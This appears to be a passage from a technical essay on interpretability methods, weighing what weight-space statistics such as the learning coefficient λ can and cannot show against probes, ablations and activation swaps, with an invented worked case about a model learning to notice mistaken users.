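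Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, one can read refusal off that layer. If changing the activations produces more refusals, the change causes refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that this is the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the mechanism will work against new attacks. An estimate of λ is also interventional evidence, because the sampler changes the weights, but it is evidence only about the average loss, and its formula has no term for refusal.

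| Claim | Is a weight-space statistic enough? | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The solution became more or less constrained | Enough | Estimates at both checkpoints with the same data and settings, from sampled weights that still make nearly the same predictions |
| Something changed at this step | Enough for a change in geometry, useful but not enough for a change in mechanism | A jump larger than the noise and the trend in other components; for a mechanism, also a change in activations or in the effects of interventions |
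| This component matters | Useful but not enough | Ablation with more than one replacement value, alone and together with likely substitutes |
| This quantity is present | Irrelevant | A probe that works on new inputs and beats both a control task and an untrained network |
| This quantity is used | Useful but not enough | Removing or swapping the quantity in the activations, compared with equal changes in random directions |
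| The network runs this algorithm | Useful but not enough | Swaps for every intermediate quantity, and the same tests for rival algorithms |
| This state means X | Irrelevant | Evidence of presence and use, and inputs that separate X from whatever usually accompanies it |

λ can suggest where to look for a quantity or an algorithm, but it can't confirm either, since in the copying network it was the same whether or not the output read the hidden unit. Rival algorithms need the same tests because more than one can pass.

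The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether a state tracks sentiment or topic requires inputs in which one changes and the other doesn't. Testing the state on data other than the data used to find it also helps. Ji and colleagues found their stack directions using synthetic brackets, then removed those directions while running Pythia-1B on natural text. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 83.6% to 58.2%. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the directions play a similar role in natural text.

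Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half to assert more than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects the papers' wording more than their findings. In a separate paper also called *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

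### Five dimensions of evaluation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a common framework for judging interpretability results because each method currently has its own measures of success, which makes methods hard to compare.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation, across inputs, between a component's score and the effect of intervening on it |
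| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them, performance kept with only them, and effects on other behaviours |
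| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

The survey gives advice on applying the framework to sparse autoencoders, circuits, probes and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour). It gives none for learning coefficients, so the scores below come from applying its definitions.

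The survey's proposed measure of attribution faithfulness can't be computed for λ. Each head has one coefficient for the whole data set, so its value is the same on every input, and the correlation between a constant and any other variable is undefined. Researchers can compare heads with one another instead, as Ji and colleagues did, but that is a coarser test.

λ does no better on completeness, because it neither selects a set of components nor reconstructs their activations. Adding up the coefficients of the parts doesn't help either. Ji and colleagues give the example of the loss (u + v)², where each weight alone has λ = 1/2 and the pair also has λ = 1/2. Each weight therefore appears to account for the whole.

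Stability is its best dimension, at least in theory. Smooth changes of coordinates leave the exact λ unchanged, and Hoogland and colleagues found stages that recurred across random seeds. Estimates of λ are less stable. For the single rescaled unit from earlier, with both weights equal to 1 and nβ = 100, a quadratic approximation gives estimates of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.14 for γ = 10, 100 and 1,000. The sensitivity to settings, which the survey measures as the range of the results divided by their mean, is about 1.0, although the exact λ is 1/2 throughout. Published values of γ differ by far more than a hundredfold. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used 0.01 and *Patterning in Practice* used 50,000, though for very different models.

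Causal validity requires tests of necessity and sufficiency, which λ does not include. The survey defines necessity as the share of performance that disappears when the components are ablated. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, necessity is 0.75. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the outputs of everything else are replaced. The sampler only makes small changes around the trained weights, so it neither removes a component nor isolates it. When heads are redundant, the effects of small changes can differ greatly from the effects of removal. λ would probably score close to zero on human interpretability, because learning that a head's coefficient rose from 12 to 17 does not help someone predict the model's answer.

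The survey acknowledges that other metrics would also be reasonable, that its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies. The framework also does not directly test whether a state's label is correct. A wrong label can help people predict a model's behaviour as long as it leads to the same predictions as the right label on the test inputs.

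### A jump in λ and a claim about mistaken users

Suppose a lab estimates the refined λ of every attention head in a language model throughout training, using conversations as data. Between steps 40,000 and 41,000, λ jumps from about 12 to 17 in three heads. The model also starts correcting users' factual errors more often. Someone concludes that the model has begun to track whether its user is mistaken.

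Several rival explanations concern the jump itself. If one of them is right, the claim loses its support, although it could still be true.

The sampler may have drifted. If the weights move so far that the sampled models predict no better than chance, the sampled loss stays roughly constant, so the estimate rises whenever the checkpoint's loss falls. This happened in Ji and colleagues' drifting chains, where the estimate for the whole model had a correlation of −0.99 with its loss. The lab should measure how far the sampled models' predictions diverge from the checkpoint's, then repeat the estimate with samples that stay close. If the jump disappears, it was an artefact of drift.

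The weights may also have settled into a minimum. For the loss ½(u − b)², where b is the distance from the trained weight to the minimum, a formula from Ji and colleagues gives an estimate of 0.25 − 37.5b² when nβ and γ are both 100. The estimate rises from 0.16 at b = 0.05 to 0.25 at b = 0, even though the curvature stays the same. A cut in the learning rate could have this effect. The lab can check by replacing the loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. The checkpoint is always at a minimum of this divergence, so a jump that came only from settling would vanish.

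Third, the jump may be part of a trend across the whole model, as in Pythia-1B's Fisher traces. If most other heads jumped at the same step, the lab has no reason to single out these three.

The change may also have happened elsewhere in the network. The lab can put the three heads' old weights into the new model and estimate λ again. If the coefficients are still about 17, changes in the heads' weights did not cause the jump, and the jump is not evidence that these heads learned something.

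Finally, the heads may have learned something unrelated to what users assert. To test this, the lab can recompute λ on text without factual assertions, such as lists of instructions. An equal jump in λ there would suggest a more general change. Conversations where the user is right would be a poor control, because a head that checks statements has to check true ones too.

If the jump remains after these checks, the lab has to examine the activations. Suppose a probe on the three heads' outputs distinguishes mistaken users from others, even on new topics, and outperforms the same probe on an untrained model. The state it detects could still track something other than whether the user is mistaken.

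| What the state may track instead | Inputs that separate it from the claim | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that often accompanies errors, such as "I'm pretty sure" | Pairs that differ in one fact, such as Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia | The probe does no better than chance on the pairs |
| Improbable text | Surprising truths and common misconceptions | The state follows how improbable a statement is, whether or not it is true |
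| False sentences from any source | The same false sentence as the user's own view and in an article that the user rejects | The state is the same in both cases |
| A correction that the model is about to make | Mistaken users who only want their sentence translated | The state disappears when no correction follows |
| Disagreement with the model's own answer | Users who are right about something the model gets wrong | The state marks these users as mistaken |

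The last result would still support a narrower claim. A model can compare a user's statement only with its own information, so any test may be able to show at most that the user disagrees with what the model would answer.

The lab must also show that the model uses the state. It can copy the state from a conversation in which the user is wrong into a matching one in which the user is right. If the claim is correct, the model should now treat the true statement as an error, for instance by marking it wrong in a quiz. If only the word "actually" becomes more likely, the state affects phrasing and little else. If the swap has no more effect than a change of the same size in a random direction, either the model doesn't use the state in these heads, or other heads carry the same information and make up for the change. To check, the lab should repeat the swap on those other heads as well.

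The swap's effects on other behaviours matter too. Suppose it changes the rate of corrections by 40 percentage points, and accuracy in arithmetic and in spelling by 5 points each. The survey's specificity score is the corrections' share of the total change, which here is 40/50, or 0.8. If the swap changed all three equally, the score would be 0.33, which would suggest general damage.

The word "begun" needs its own test, because if the probe and the swap work just as well at step 39,000, the jump marks something else. A rise in both λ and the probe's accuracy over the same training run is not enough. In Pythia-1B, both rose during training, but not at the same steps. The λ estimates from the drifting chains had a median correlation of 0.75 with how well a probe could predict the distance to the last unclosed bracket, but the correlation was only 0.05 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

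Even a perfect match in timing would not show that the change in these heads made the model correct users more often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts how Catherine Olsson and colleagues tested a similar claim about induction heads. They altered the architecture so that the induction circuit could form in a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise lack, and deeper models gained it earlier. Here, the lab could resume training from step 40,000 with the three heads frozen. If the model learned to correct users just as quickly, it did not need the change in those heads.

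### When to start with the weights

In this invented case, the lab used λ to identify three heads and one interval of training to examine before anyone had thought about mistaken users. A probe couldn't have done that, because someone has to choose and label a quantity before training the probe, whereas estimating λ requires only a network, a loss and some data.

Researchers can also repeat the same measurement on every component and checkpoint, as in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues contrast this with circuit accounts, which people assemble by hand for one task and one checkpoint at a time.

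*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, argues for focusing on transitions because there are far fewer of them than possible end states. For example, ten independent yes-or-no transitions can produce 1,024 different networks. The talk reports support for this approach in toy models and small language models. The approach would save less effort in a large model if the transitions overlapped or depended on one another.

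Screening the weights can also find a component that ablation misses. Ji and colleagues describe a hypothetical component that adds a fixed output at each position and also responds to the context. On synthetic data without the relevant context, replacing its output with the average for that position changes nothing, so this ablation makes the component look inactive. Its λ is still positive, because changing the weights would alter the fixed output. A researcher who followed up on λ could discover the response to context by intervening on data that includes that context.

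The main cost is sampling. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used eight chains of 4,000 steps for each estimate.

| Study | What the cost covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | all checkpoints of a two-layer language model | about 200 hours on one A100 GPU |
| Hoogland and colleagues | further runs of that model, with fewer chains | about 2 TPU-hours per run |
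| *Dynamics of Transient Structure* | one training run of a small regression transformer | about 1 TPU-hour |
| Lau and colleagues | training a small language model and estimating λ once, at the end | about 30 minutes on one A100 GPU |

These networks are tiny by current standards, and most of the figures are for λ of the whole network. Estimating λ separately for each part requires many more estimates. Ji and colleagues' first sweep of Pythia-1B required 49,588, covering every head, MLP and layer, plus the full model, at each checkpoint for two versions of the task. A sensible compromise is to start with few chains and run careful estimates only at the checkpoints around a jump.

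Screening heads one at a time can miss a change that is spread across many heads. The survey describes experiments in which a model's abilities changed sharply even though each head changed gradually, because the small contributions added up. In such a case, λ may not jump for any single head.

Researchers who already know which ability they care about can start with better tools. Olsson and colleagues tracked learning from context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, a comparison that requires no sampling. If the lab had suspected from the start that its model was learning to notice mistaken users, it could have run a probe on the Canberra and Sydney pairs at every checkpoint.
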